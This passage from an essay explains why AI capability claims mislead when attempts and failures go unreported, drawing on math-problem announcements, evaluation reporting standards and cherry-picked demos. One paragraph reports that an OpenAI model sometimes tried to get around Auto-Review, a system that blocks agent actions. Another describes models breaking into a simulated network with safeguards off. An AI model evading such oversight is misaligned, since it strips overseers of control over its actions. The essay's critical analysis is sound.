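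Anthropic also reported that 13 of 16 participants in the phage exercise said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in another exercise. These are the participants' own judgements, but readers at least know the denominator. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic should state what higher result would have led it to conclude that the model had crossed the next danger threshold.

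In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a success rate over repeated runs rather than a single break-in. Both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The institute also disclosed the conditions that made the task easier than a real attack: the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error had given the models extra access at the start.

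A longer perfect record is stronger evidence. If a system succeeds in five out of five independent attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be as low as 55%, the lowest rate at which such a record would occur at least 5% of the time. For 20 out of 20, that rate is 86%.

The same calculation applies when a dangerous behaviour never occurs in testing. If 20 attempts produce no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 14%. For a larger number of attempts, n, the upper limit is roughly 3/n, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 attempts with no cases.

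OpenAI's announcement reports that in one internal test, GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around a decision by Auto-Review, a system that can block an agent's actions. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 0.29% of the time. The announcement doesn't give the number of trials, so it's unclear how strong this evidence of improvement is. Sol's rate could mean a single case in about 345 trials. With that many trials, Astra would have had a 37% chance of showing no cases even if its true rate were the same as Sol's. With several thousand, a score of zero would be convincing evidence of an improvement.

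### Academic studies that test weaker models

Published results can also make AI seem less capable than it is. Gringras and Salahshoor examined academic papers that evaluate large language models in areas such as medicine, law, coding and education. Of 112,303 candidate papers from January 2022 to April 2026, 18,574 met their criteria. They compared the models in these papers with the strongest model publicly available at the time of testing.

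They measured the difference with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks and gives GPT-5 a score of 150. The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind, and the gap was growing by about four points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later, larger Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

The size of this gap is uncertain because most papers don't say when the researchers ran their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the dates. An estimate that is too late makes the gap look larger if stronger models came out in the meantime. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was 3.52 points, about a third of the main figure. Researchers who record the date may also choose models more carefully, so the true figure for all papers could lie between the two.

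Some researchers use an older model because publication takes time, and others may choose a cheaper version of a current one. They can also limit a strong model during testing, for example by giving it no tools or turning off its extended reasoning. Only 21.2% of the full-text papers on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was on or off.

Gringras and Salahshoor show how small limitations can add up with a hypothetical calculation. If nine aspects of a set-up each preserve 90% of a model's capability, only 39% remains overall. The calculation treats the nine losses as independent, which they acknowledge is a simplification, because a strength in one area may compensate for a weakness in another.

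The problem worsens when authors describe their results as findings about AI in general. By the audit's estimate, 52.5% of abstracts did this. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a study in which the small model GPT-4o mini fails at medical diagnosis without reasoning, tools or web search. The abstract concludes that language models fail at diagnosis, and a newspaper then reports that AI does. A doctor cannot tell from the headline that a stronger system might have succeeded.

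Whether it would have succeeded is unknown, because Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests with newer models. They stress that a result is not wrong just because the model tested was weaker than the best one. Some tasks may be too hard for every current system. The audit therefore shows that many papers support narrower conclusions than their abstracts suggest, but it does not measure how much those papers underestimate AI.

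These papers don't cancel out the exaggeration in company announcements. A hospital manager who reads medical journals may expect too little of AI, while a customer who reads product announcements expects too much. Even someone who reads both may not be able to combine them sensibly, because a company's best result and an academic result from a weaker model come from different systems tested under different conditions.

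### What reporting standards ask developers to disclose

McCaslin and colleagues developed STREAM with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Under STREAM, developers should report the number of test questions, an example question, the scoring method and the exact model version, besides the statistics and number of runs. They should also explain which safeguards were active and how they tried to get the best performance from the model. If they compare the model with people, they should describe those people and how they were tested.

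STREAM also calls for developers to report what results would have changed their conclusion, and whether they recorded these conditions in advance. Recording them in advance makes it harder to dismiss an unwelcome score. When details of a weapons-related test could help people misuse a model, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving those details to an independent body, which can then add a statement to the published report.

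The standard currently covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, although its authors believe it would be fairly easy to extend to areas such as cybersecurity. It assesses the quality of the reporting, not the test, so a developer could meet every requirement while using questions that reveal little about real danger.

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviews 68 papers and proposes a short summary to accompany each model. For each ability tested, the summary gives the benchmark, the score, the scoring method and the instructions used to prompt the model. It also lists the languages tested and any outside assessments of risk.

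Dhar and colleagues filled in sample cards from developers' published information. Their card for Qwen3-4B-Base lists no scoring method for six of the eleven capability scores. The cards have no separate column for the number of attempts, so a developer could fill one in without revealing whether a score came from a single run or ten. Listing a scoring method such as "pass@1" would help, but it wouldn't show how many runs the developer averaged or whether the developer reported only the best run.

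*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that automatically collects existing benchmark results. It records who ran each test, what settings they used and which part of a benchmark each score refers to. It also flags missing information and cases where organisations report different scores. Its database covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and more than 100,000 results.

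Reuel and colleagues used a system that checks benchmark documentation to measure how much information was available. In 96.5% of cases, the documentation lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat a test, such as the temperature, the maximum answer length or whether the model used extended reasoning. Where both a developer and an outside organisation had reported results, the outside reports contained 16.6% of this information and the developers' reports contained none. The typical benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation that the system checks for.

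Some of the gaps may come from the database itself. Volunteers and software convert some of its records from other formats, and they could miss information in a footnote or a long system card. Developers may therefore sometimes publish these settings even though the database's figure for them is 0%, but someone using such a database to compare results would not find the settings.

Outside checks are also rare. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one organisation had reported a result. Of the groups of results from several organisations, 51.9% contained results that differed by more than the system's 5% threshold. Different settings could explain many of these disagreements, but when the settings aren't reported, a reader can't tell whether one organisation used a better set-up, made more attempts or was lucky.

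## Open mathematical problems: solutions announced and problems attempted

A benchmark score includes the failures, because readers know how many tasks the test contains. Open problems in mathematics come with no such list, and companies and hobbyists choose which ones to try. For much of 2026, they announced solutions without saying how many problems they had attempted. Some of those numbers came out later, so readers can compare the original announcements with a fuller record.

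### Early solutions to Erdős problems

Many of the first solutions answered questions that Erdős had posed. In January 2026, a user of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro obtained a new proof for problem 281 on Bloom's website, which collects these questions. Tao thought this was perhaps the clearest case so far of an AI system solving an open problem. But he warned, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*, that successes go viral while people rarely publish failures. Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven had just set up a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems. It showed success rates of 1% to 2%, and most of the successes were on easier problems.

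A rate that low can still produce a steady stream of news. One attempt at each of 700 open problems would yield seven to 14 solutions. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes a similar effort from that month, in which a team led by Google DeepMind used the company's Gemini model to evaluate 700 conjectures that Bloom's website marked as open. The team solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more in old papers. The four new solutions make up 0.6% of the list, and all 13 make up 1.9%.

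The public record can become one-sided even if nobody hides anything. Suppose 50 hobbyists each try ten problems with a success rate of 1%. On average, they will post five solutions, and the other 495 attempts will go unreported. Much of the early work was done this way. Bloom told Quanta Magazine he was surprised that most of the new results came from hobbyists and undergraduates using publicly available models.

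Two of them, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, gave GPT-5.2 batches of problems. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto posted about what the pair believed was the first Erdős problem a language model had solved on its own. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had published the answer in 1977. The pair had another success ten days later, and that one proved to be genuine.

Tao returned to the subject in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. Adamczewski and Bloom quote him as saying that most of the evidence had "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". He added that some of the solutions might already be partly in the literature.

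January's low success rates were soon out of date. Tao thought then that even moderately difficult Erdős problems might remain out of reach. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved one of Erdős's best-known conjectures, made in 1946, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation. Knowing every failure in the database would have given a reader a good picture of January's models, but that reader would probably have underestimated the models available in May.

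### Ten solutions for $2,000

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced results that an early version of GPT-6 Astra had produced on ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. It also published versions of the proofs written in Lean, a widely used proof assistant. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company's estimate that the tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost about $2,000 in total at the prices of the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

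The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) noticed the same day that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent money on and failed to solve. He also took the $2,000 to be the cost of each solution, ten times OpenAI's figure. A month later a Mastodon user, theHigherGeometer (2026), passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems, which would make its success rate 2%. The figure of 500 is hearsay from unnamed sources and is not evidence of the real number.

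Successful attempts can account for a tiny part of the total cost, as Adamczewski and Bloom showed by publishing both figures. Besides their main test on 68 conjectures from the Erdős collection, they gave GPT-6 Astra many extra attempts with varying budgets. It resolved five of the conjectures at least once. The cheapest success on each cost between $47 and $617, for a total of $1,586. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000.

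A company with the same record could truthfully announce that it had found five solutions with $1,586 worth of tokens, and leave out more than 99% of its spending. Readers can't tell from the August announcement whether OpenAI's ratio was similar.

### From one famous problem to 372 results

On 8 September, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, it disclosed more about its unsuccessful work. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the question was whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's model proved that it can.

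OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company first tried its new internal model on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents had solved a related question about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once and reached the solution 88 hours after the start. The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens in all, 130 billion of them on Navier–Stokes.

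These figures give a fair idea of the total effort, but not a success rate. Six Millennium problems were open, but OpenAI cut short its work on the others once Navier–Stokes looked promising, so "one in six" would be a poor summary. Staff also contributed to the success by choosing which versions of the problem to assign and using OpenAI's Codex software to share useful ideas among the groups of agents.

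By 21 September the same model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. OpenAI published the results on 6 October, in 722 papers on 372 problems. This time the number of problems attempted was also reported. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) and TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) both report that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000.

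The 372 results amount to 9.3% of the 4,000 problems, but not all of them are complete solutions. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) describes them as resolving a problem or making substantial progress on it. The table shows the breakdown from *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), with shares of the 4,000 problems calculated from it. The groups overlap because a proof in Lean may cover only a special case.

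| Group | Results | Share of the 372 | Share of about 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All results | 372 | 100% | 9.3% |
| Problem fully solved | about 234 | 63% | 5.9% |
| Special cases solved | about 100 | 27% | 2.5% |
| Complete proof in Lean | about 156 | 42% | 3.9% |
| Repaired by 10 October | 14 | 3.8% | 0.4% |
| Withdrawn by 10 October | 3 | 0.8% | 0.1% |

The success rate also depends on the number of attempts at each problem. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. This shows that the successful attempts were simple, but not how many times OpenAI repeated the prompt before one worked. The average success rate is 9.3% if OpenAI ran the model once on each problem, but could be as low as 0.9% if it ran the model ten times on each.

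OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive service for individuals. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of this computing at $100 to $1,000. The model attempted about 11 problems for every result, so if a failure cost as much as a success, OpenAI spent about $1,100 to $11,000 per result. The true figure may be higher, because failed attempts often run until they reach a limit. Some successes also took far more computing than the average. One of the most important results, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure.

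Leech and colleagues note that the overall rate is much lower than the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. That figure probably comes from a chart that OpenAI published with the Navier–Stokes solution. The Chinese business news outlet Yicai describes the chart in *OpenAI内部模型88小时暴力攻克千禧年数学难题* (2026), an item about the 88 hours that OpenAI's internal model worked on the problem. In the chart, the internal model's best result was nearly 48% of a selected set of open problems, almost three times GPT-6 Astra's best.

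A 45% success rate on 4,000 problems would have produced about 1,800 results. The two rates could both be accurate, since the selected problems may have been easier or the model may have had more computing time for each. The earlier figure had a denominator, but it was little use for predicting the October results unless readers knew how OpenAI had selected the problems.

Leech and colleagues found that the release covered 90 of the 500 problems that AI systems had ranked as the most important in mathematics. That is 18%, about twice the overall rate of 9%. The overall rate therefore does not mean that the model solved only the easy problems, although importance is not the same as difficulty. The result is a clear change from January, when the successes clustered around easier questions.

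### Tests with a fixed list

FrontierMath Erdős, the test by Adamczewski and Bloom, fixed the problems, the budget and the number of attempts in advance. From 652 open problems, Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were interesting and difficult enough that a human solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. An early version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, or 3%. OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 resolved none.

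Astra also disproved a third conjecture, which Erdős had first considered in 1931, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it because the attempt cost $405 and their fixed rules set a limit of $300. The software that tracked spending had underestimated the cost because it used the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol as a stand-in, and Astra's turned out to be about twice as high. With that result, the score would have been 4.4%. If they had counted every conjecture that Astra resolved in any of the extra attempts, it would have been 7.4%.

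Two successes against none is weak evidence that Astra is better than another model. If the two models were equally good, both successes would fall to Astra by luck about a quarter of the time. The extra attempts are more convincing:

| Conjecture | Astra's result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
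| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra resolved conjectures 74 and 126 every time, so its two successes in the main test were probably not luck. Of the other 63 conjectures, 56 had between two and five completed attempts each, and all 172 attempts failed. If all 68 conjectures had been equally hard, the 14 successes in the table would have been spread over about a dozen of them. Repetition helped with a few problems near the limit of Astra's ability and made no difference to most of the rest.

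Two other projects also reported results for a whole list. In May 2026, Tsoukalas and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran an agent on all 353 statements from the Erdős collection that contributors to an open-source library had translated into Lean. The agent resolved nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine statements belonged to seven problems, since some were parts or variants of the same question, and that the agent had unambiguously resolved four of the seven.

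First Proof uses problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but not yet published. In the first round, OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems and shared its proof attempts (OpenAI, *Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). The organisers ran the second round themselves with four AI systems. Thirty expert referees graded 39 submissions without knowing which system had written them, and at least one system passed on seven of the ten problems.

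The 70% figure counts a problem as solved if any of the four systems passed it. Since the four together passed seven problems, at least one must have passed two or more, and the best may have passed all seven. A mathematician with access to only one system could therefore expect a success rate anywhere from very low to 70%, depending on the system.

### Why the rates can't be ranked

| Test | Problems | How they were selected | What counted | Rate |
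|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, January | 700 | Marked open on Bloom's website | New solution, or an old one found | 1.9% |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues, May | 353 | Available in Lean | Statement resolved in Lean | 2.5% |
| FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra | 68 | Interest and difficulty | Conjecture resolved in Lean for up to $300 | 2.9% |
| OpenAI, October | about 4,000 | By OpenAI | Solution or substantial progress | 9.3% |
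| First Proof, second round | 10 | Already solved, but unpublished | Referees passed at least one of four systems | 70% |

Astra faced much harder problems than those in the May test, though the results were similar, at 2.9% for Astra and 2.5% in May. The May test included whatever problems the library's contributors had happened to translate. Bloom had previously criticised using his whole collection as a benchmark because many of its problems were obscure and had simple solutions.

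The same model can have very different success rates on different tests. If the internal model's 48% on OpenAI's chart was nearly three times Astra's best result, Astra solved roughly 16% of that selected set, compared with 3% of Bloom's. Bloom tested a slightly earlier version, but the choice of problems and the test conditions probably account for most of the gap.

Requiring a proof in Lean also lowers a score, especially when an argument relies on a theorem missing from Lean's library, because the model then has to prove that theorem too within the same budget. In First Proof, the systems wrote ordinary mathematical prose. OpenAI's October rate would fall from 9.3% to 3.9% if only complete Lean proofs counted, even though the mathematics would be the same.

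Every problem in First Proof had a known short proof, but some conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős may be impossible to prove or disprove from the axioms that Lean uses. Adding problems that a system cannot solve lowers its success rate without making the system any worse. If no current system could solve 3,000 of OpenAI's 4,000 problems, the model's success rate on the other 1,000 would be 37%.

A fixed list is most useful for comparing models with each other, or newer models with older ones, though this too becomes harder with time. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* warns that published solutions will eventually enter the training data of new models, which could then score by remembering them. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest dropping conjectures resolved before a model's training ended, but that removes the problems that earlier systems solved.

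### What one valid proof settles

Some people would say that this counting is irrelevant, because one valid proof is enough to show what AI can do. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls recent results an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics. A single AI disproof of a famous conjecture is enough to refute the view that no AI system could produce one.

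A valid proof doesn't show how likely a system is to solve the next problem, or even the same one again. Astra's disproof of conjecture 74 and its proof of conjecture 548 are equally valid, but Astra succeeded in all six attempts at the first and one of three at the second. If a system succeeds in its only attempt, its true success rate could plausibly be as low as 5%. If a developer doesn't say how many attempts it made, the proof sets no useful lower limit on that rate.

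The cost of the next solution is just as uncertain. Astra's disproofs of conjecture 74 ranged in cost from $47 to $271, a nearly sixfold difference for the same problem and model. A proof also doesn't show that the result is new or that the system worked alone. Barreto and Price could have had a valid proof at Christmas without being the first to solve the problem.

A failed attempt, like a successful one, is not conclusive evidence of what a system can do. In the main test, Astra failed on conjectures 548 and 571 but solved both later with a larger budget. Someone who had read only the benchmark score might have concluded that Astra could not solve them.

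For mathematicians, a low success rate may matter less than the price of a solution. At $300 per attempt and a success rate of 3%, a solution costs about $10,000 on average, which Adamczewski and Bloom consider modest for an important open problem. Unlike lottery players, who lose money on average, a research institute that buys attempts at this price may get excellent value, provided that a proof assistant can pick out the successes. But an institute that believed the success rate was 45% would budget only about $670 per solution and run out of money long before it had solved the problems on its list.

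### What mathematicians asked developers to disclose

In September 2026, nine mathematicians formed the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. According to the group's website, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, OpenAI had approached some of them about an external advisory board, and they decided to set up an independent group instead. One member, Hairer (2026), writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that members are unpaid and, apart from confidentiality requirements, have signed nothing that limits what they can say publicly.

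OpenAI announced that it had many results but gave no details. AGMAI surveyed other mathematicians about the announcement, asking how AI companies should release results, and received over 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), published on 29 September, first recommends that companies stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. It then lists what companies that continue should disclose. OpenAI consulted AGMAI and said that it had drawn on the recommendations for its release a week later.

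| AGMAI's recommendation | OpenAI's release on 6 October |
|---|---|
| The number of comparable problems that the model failed to solve | A total of about 4,000 problems attempted |
| The prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning for each result | Both for ten of the 372 results |
| The time and estimated cost for each result | Estimates in ChatGPT Pro use, about three hours on average |
| Proofs in formal language as far as possible | Complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results |
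| A repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI's own repository on GitHub, while it looks into alternatives |

The word "comparable" makes the first recommendation more demanding than a request for a simple total. A reader who wants to know a model's chance of solving a hard problem in number theory needs to know how many similar problems it failed to solve, not how it did across all of mathematics. AGMAI also asks companies to explain how they chose the problems, which would help readers judge whether a company had picked easy problems or padded its list with hopeless ones.

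However, a problem's difficulty is hard to judge before anyone has solved it, and a company that has already seen the results could decide in its own favor which failures were comparable. Publishing the list of problems before the first attempt would mostly prevent this. Adamczewski and Bloom's list will meet that condition for every future model.

AGMAI can't enforce any of this, and according to its website, the companies remain responsible for their own decisions. Most British games failed to comply fully with rules on loot-box odds that were also voluntary. However, OpenAI, which in August hadn't said how many problems it had attempted, gave a rough number in October after mathematicians had publicly asked for it.

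## Selected demonstrations: sample texts, videos and product demos

OpenAI's October release of mathematics results eventually came with a rough total of problems attempted, so readers could estimate a success rate. Demonstrations, such as sample texts or videos of robots at work, usually come without a total. A video of a robot making a sandwich shows that the robot succeeded once but, unlike a benchmark score, doesn't show how often it would succeed.

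Viewers can learn little from a demo video about how often a robot succeeds. A robot that succeeds 95% of the time and one that succeeds 5% of the time can produce identical footage, although the second needs 20 attempts on average to get it.

### Outputs, tasks and conditions

Developers can make many attempts at a task and show the best one. They can show what the system does well and leave out what it does badly. They can also give the system hints or human help that it wouldn't normally have, or edit the result. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, warns of all three in robot videos. Viewers may be seeing the only success in 100 attempts, a scene arranged to avoid anything the robot can't handle, or footage edited to make the robot look faster and more reliable.

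Each kind of selection calls for a different disclosure. Viewers can correct for selected outputs if they know the number of attempts, but not for selected tasks, because a robot that folds T-shirts 20 times out of 20 may be unable to fold a shirt with buttons. For selected conditions, they need a description of the set-up. In BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain*, a researcher says a robot's success rate on an air fryer task rose from 5% to 95% after the team spent about half an hour improving how they explained the task to the model.

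### Sample texts from GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model, in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The announcement included eight sample texts, and OpenAI labelled each with the number of tries it took. Three came from the first try, one came from the second, and the others took 5, 10, 25 and 25.

That makes 70 tries for eight texts, a success rate of about 11% if OpenAI stopped at the first good text each time. For topics that were common in the training data, such as Brexit or The Lord of the Rings, OpenAI estimated that about half of the outputs were reasonable. At that rate, the chance of 24 failures in a row is about 1 in 17 million. So either the two prompts that took 25 tries were much harder for the model, or OpenAI wanted something better than "reasonable".

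The labels accounted for the selection of outputs but not of tasks. In a footnote, OpenAI admitted to "some meta-cherry-picking" because it had hand-picked the samples it published, though it believed they were fairly representative. In May 2019 it released about 250,000 outputs for each combination of model and settings, too many to pick by hand.

The Guardian selected differently in September 2020, when it published an essay by OpenAI's later model GPT-3 under the headline "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" A student, Liam Porr, had used the model to generate eight essays. The editor Amana Fontanella-Khan then combined the parts she found most thought-provoking, according to Tobitt's *Guardian opinion editor was ‘blown away’ by AI-written comment piece* (2020). The Next Web's *The Guardian’s GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020)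 pointed out on the day the essay was published that the newspaper disclosed the human help only in a note beneath the text.

Combining the best parts of several outputs can exaggerate a system's ability far more than choosing the best whole output. Suppose a model writes each paragraph of a five-paragraph essay well a quarter of the time. A single essay is good throughout about 0.1% of the time, and at least one of eight is good throughout about 0.8% of the time. But an editor who can take each paragraph from any of the eight essays can assemble a completely good one 59% of the time.

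Some readers complained that the editing made it hard to judge GPT-3's ability. Fontanella-Khan answered that the newspaper also edits human writers and that the piece represented the best of what GPT-3 could produce. The comparison with human writers is fair, but GPT-3 never produced this essay as a single text.

### Google's Gemini video

In December 2023, Google introduced its Gemini model with a video in which the model seemed to discuss what it saw and heard with a person in real time. Gemini had instead received still images and typed prompts, as Google confirmed in the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*. In the video, the person squeezes a rubber duck and mentions the squeak, and Gemini works out what the duck is made of. In the actual exchange, Google showed Gemini a picture of the duck and typed that it squeaks.

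Google published many of the real prompts on the day it released the video. In *How it's Made*, Chen (2023) shows that before Gemini tracked a ball hidden under one of three cups, Google gave it two worked examples of how a swap changes the ball's position. Another prompt set out the rules of a geography game that Gemini seemed to invent in the video. Chen admits that Gemini sometimes lost track of the ball, especially when the person swapped two empty cups, but gives no success rate.

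Viewers who didn't find this article learned much less. *Google Unlists Gemini Video After NAD Inquiry* (Mon, 2024) notes that the video opened with the words "Sequences shortened throughout". Google mentioned the reduced delays only in the video's description, and viewers had to click "more" to see that part.

In Robison (2023), *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*, Hsiao defends the Gemini video as "completely real". The prompts and answers may well have been real, but the video did not show the actual conditions. The trade magazine Assembly reports that Google researchers also picked the best interactions and edited them together. Even a viewer who allowed for this selection would have believed that Gemini could follow live speech and video.

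In September 2024, Google hid the video from search results after an inquiry by the National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body of the American advertising industry. BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video* (2024) describes an inquiry into how Gemini responds to speech and video, and how quickly. It doesn't mention an omitted failure rate. The division did not rule on the merits.

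### How much generated video ends up on screen

OpenAI presented the short film Air Head in March 2024 as an example of what artists could do with Sora, its video generator. In fxguide's *Actually using SORA* (2024), Patrick Cederberg of Shy Kids, which made the film, guessed that they had generated 300 times as much footage as they used. He also estimated that they had generated "hundreds" of clips, each 10 to 20 seconds long, for about a minute and a half of film. Even 999 clips of 20 seconds would make the ratio only about 220 to 1, so at least one of his estimates must be off.

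The ratio isn't a failure rate, because an editor may use only three seconds of a good 20-second clip. Shy Kids worked like documentary makers, who gather plenty of material and then look for a story in it. Cederberg guessed that Sora followed an instruction to pan the camera about six times in ten, which is closer to a success rate.

Shy Kids also altered the clips they kept. They removed a face that Sora sometimes put on the balloon, adjusted the speed of many clips and increased the resolution of all of them. Futurism reported that the film took more human work than OpenAI initially suggested. OpenAI's *Sora* (2024), the page presenting the film, now states that the artists edited the videos and were free to modify what Sora generated.

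In June 2025, a 30-second television advertisement that P.J. Accetturo made with Google's Veo 3 ran during the NBA basketball finals. It was for Kalshi, a company that lets people bet on events. The next day, PetaPixel's *The ‘Most Unhinged’ AI-Generated Gambling Ad Ran During the NBA Finals* (2025) quoted Accetturo's estimate that it took 300 to 400 generations to get 15 usable clips.

About 4% to 5% of the generated clips were therefore usable. Accetturo kept revising the prompts, so this isn't the success rate of any single prompt. According to NPR's *An AI video ad is making a splash* (2025), Kalshi put the cost of prompting at under $2,000. That is less than $134 per usable clip. An advertiser would probably care more about that price than about the failures, but someone who saw only the finished commercial might expect a usable clip from the first prompt.

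### A browser built by agents

In January 2026, the coding company Cursor showed a web browser that its agents had built. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that the browser "kind of works" and that the agents had run for a week without human help. The post got more than six million views (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*). Hundreds of agents worked at once, and at the end of each cycle another agent judged whether the project was complete (Willison, 2026, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*).

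Cursor had made the code public, so outsiders could check it. Within two days, a developer who goes by embedding-shapes reported on emsh.cat (2026) that no saved version of the code seemed to compile cleanly, which it must do to become a working program. But the browser ran for Willison a few days later, so either Cursor had repaired it or the faults didn't prevent it from running. Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), which reposts part of Willison's account, describes a Google homepage that looked mostly right, apart from badly styled buttons and a huge stray plus sign.

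Cursor chose the task. A browser is a very complicated program, but Willison had noted that standard tests exist for browsers, which makes the work much easier for agents. The result is therefore weak evidence of how agents would do on an equally large project without such tests.

### Robot videos with and without a success rate

In December 2025, Physical Intelligence, the company behind the air fryer test, published a success rate beside its videos in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics*. The robots attempted household tasks such as using a key, making a peanut butter sandwich and washing a greasy pan. On average, they succeeded 52% of the time and got 72% of the way through a task. A comparison model without the company's earlier robot training never succeeded and got 9% of the way, a difference that videos of successes alone could not have shown.

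Benjie Holson, an outsider, had proposed the tasks in a blog post, so Physical Intelligence had less freedom to choose easy ones. The company also disclosed where it had changed the conditions. Its robot picked the key up from a table, whereas in Holson's version a person hands it over. The robot could peel an orange only with a tool, which broke the rules, so the company didn't count that as a success.

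The 52% is still an average, so the rate for any one task could be much higher or lower. The company also acknowledged that it hadn't done everything it could to raise the rate.

In a live demonstration, the presenter cannot choose the best attempt afterwards. On 21 October 2026, the Chinese company Unitree released a video of its new humanoid robot, the H2-X, doing a flip after jumping from a platform about four metres high. The next day, the robot failed a side flip at an event in Hangzhou and lost part of a leg, according to Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026). A single live failure is also weak evidence of how reliable the robot is, since a robot that succeeds 95% of the time would fail one attempt in 20.

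Viewers may not know whether a robot is acting on its own. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten videos from six robot makers. Three, all by Figure, came with a statement that the robot was autonomous, and a fourth had partial labels. Five had no such statement, and the site could not check the last one. The sample is too small to show how common the omission is.

### The case for showing the best attempt

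One defence of these demonstrations is that they are meant to show what is possible, and a single success is enough for that. Holson's reaction supports this. In Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, Holson, who set the tasks, explains that they were meant to defeat current methods, for example by requiring a sense of touch or many-fingered hands. Physical Intelligence solved them using cameras and simple grippers. Its success rate of 52% was more than enough to show that current methods could work, and Holson conceded having been wrong.

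The browser dispute also ended up supporting the defence. After criticising Cursor, embedding-shapes spent three days directing a single agent, which wrote a working browser in 20,000 lines of code (Willison, 2026, *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*), whereas Cursor's agents had written about 1.6 million. Agents could evidently build a simple browser, even though Cursor's demonstration had been poor evidence of it.

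The defence fails when a demonstration was not made under the conditions it implies. Google's video did not show that Gemini could hold a spoken conversation about live video, because Gemini did not do this when the video was made. For the same reason, The Guardian's essay did not prove that GPT-3 could write an essay of that quality without an editor.

A second defence is that audiences expect companies to show their best work and allow for it, and some clearly do. Futurism introduced its report on Air Head with the saying "never trust a tech demo", but acknowledged that the film had impressed it enough to cover at the time. In the experiments on company founders, people who had confirmed that the examples were one-sided still tended to follow them.

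Even viewers who expect selection can't tell how much to allow for. OpenAI's published GPT-2 samples each took between one and 25 tries, and the texts don't show how many. Someone who correctly guessed that Accetturo had discarded some clips would not have known whether it was half or 95%.

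## What readers and users believe about AI success rates

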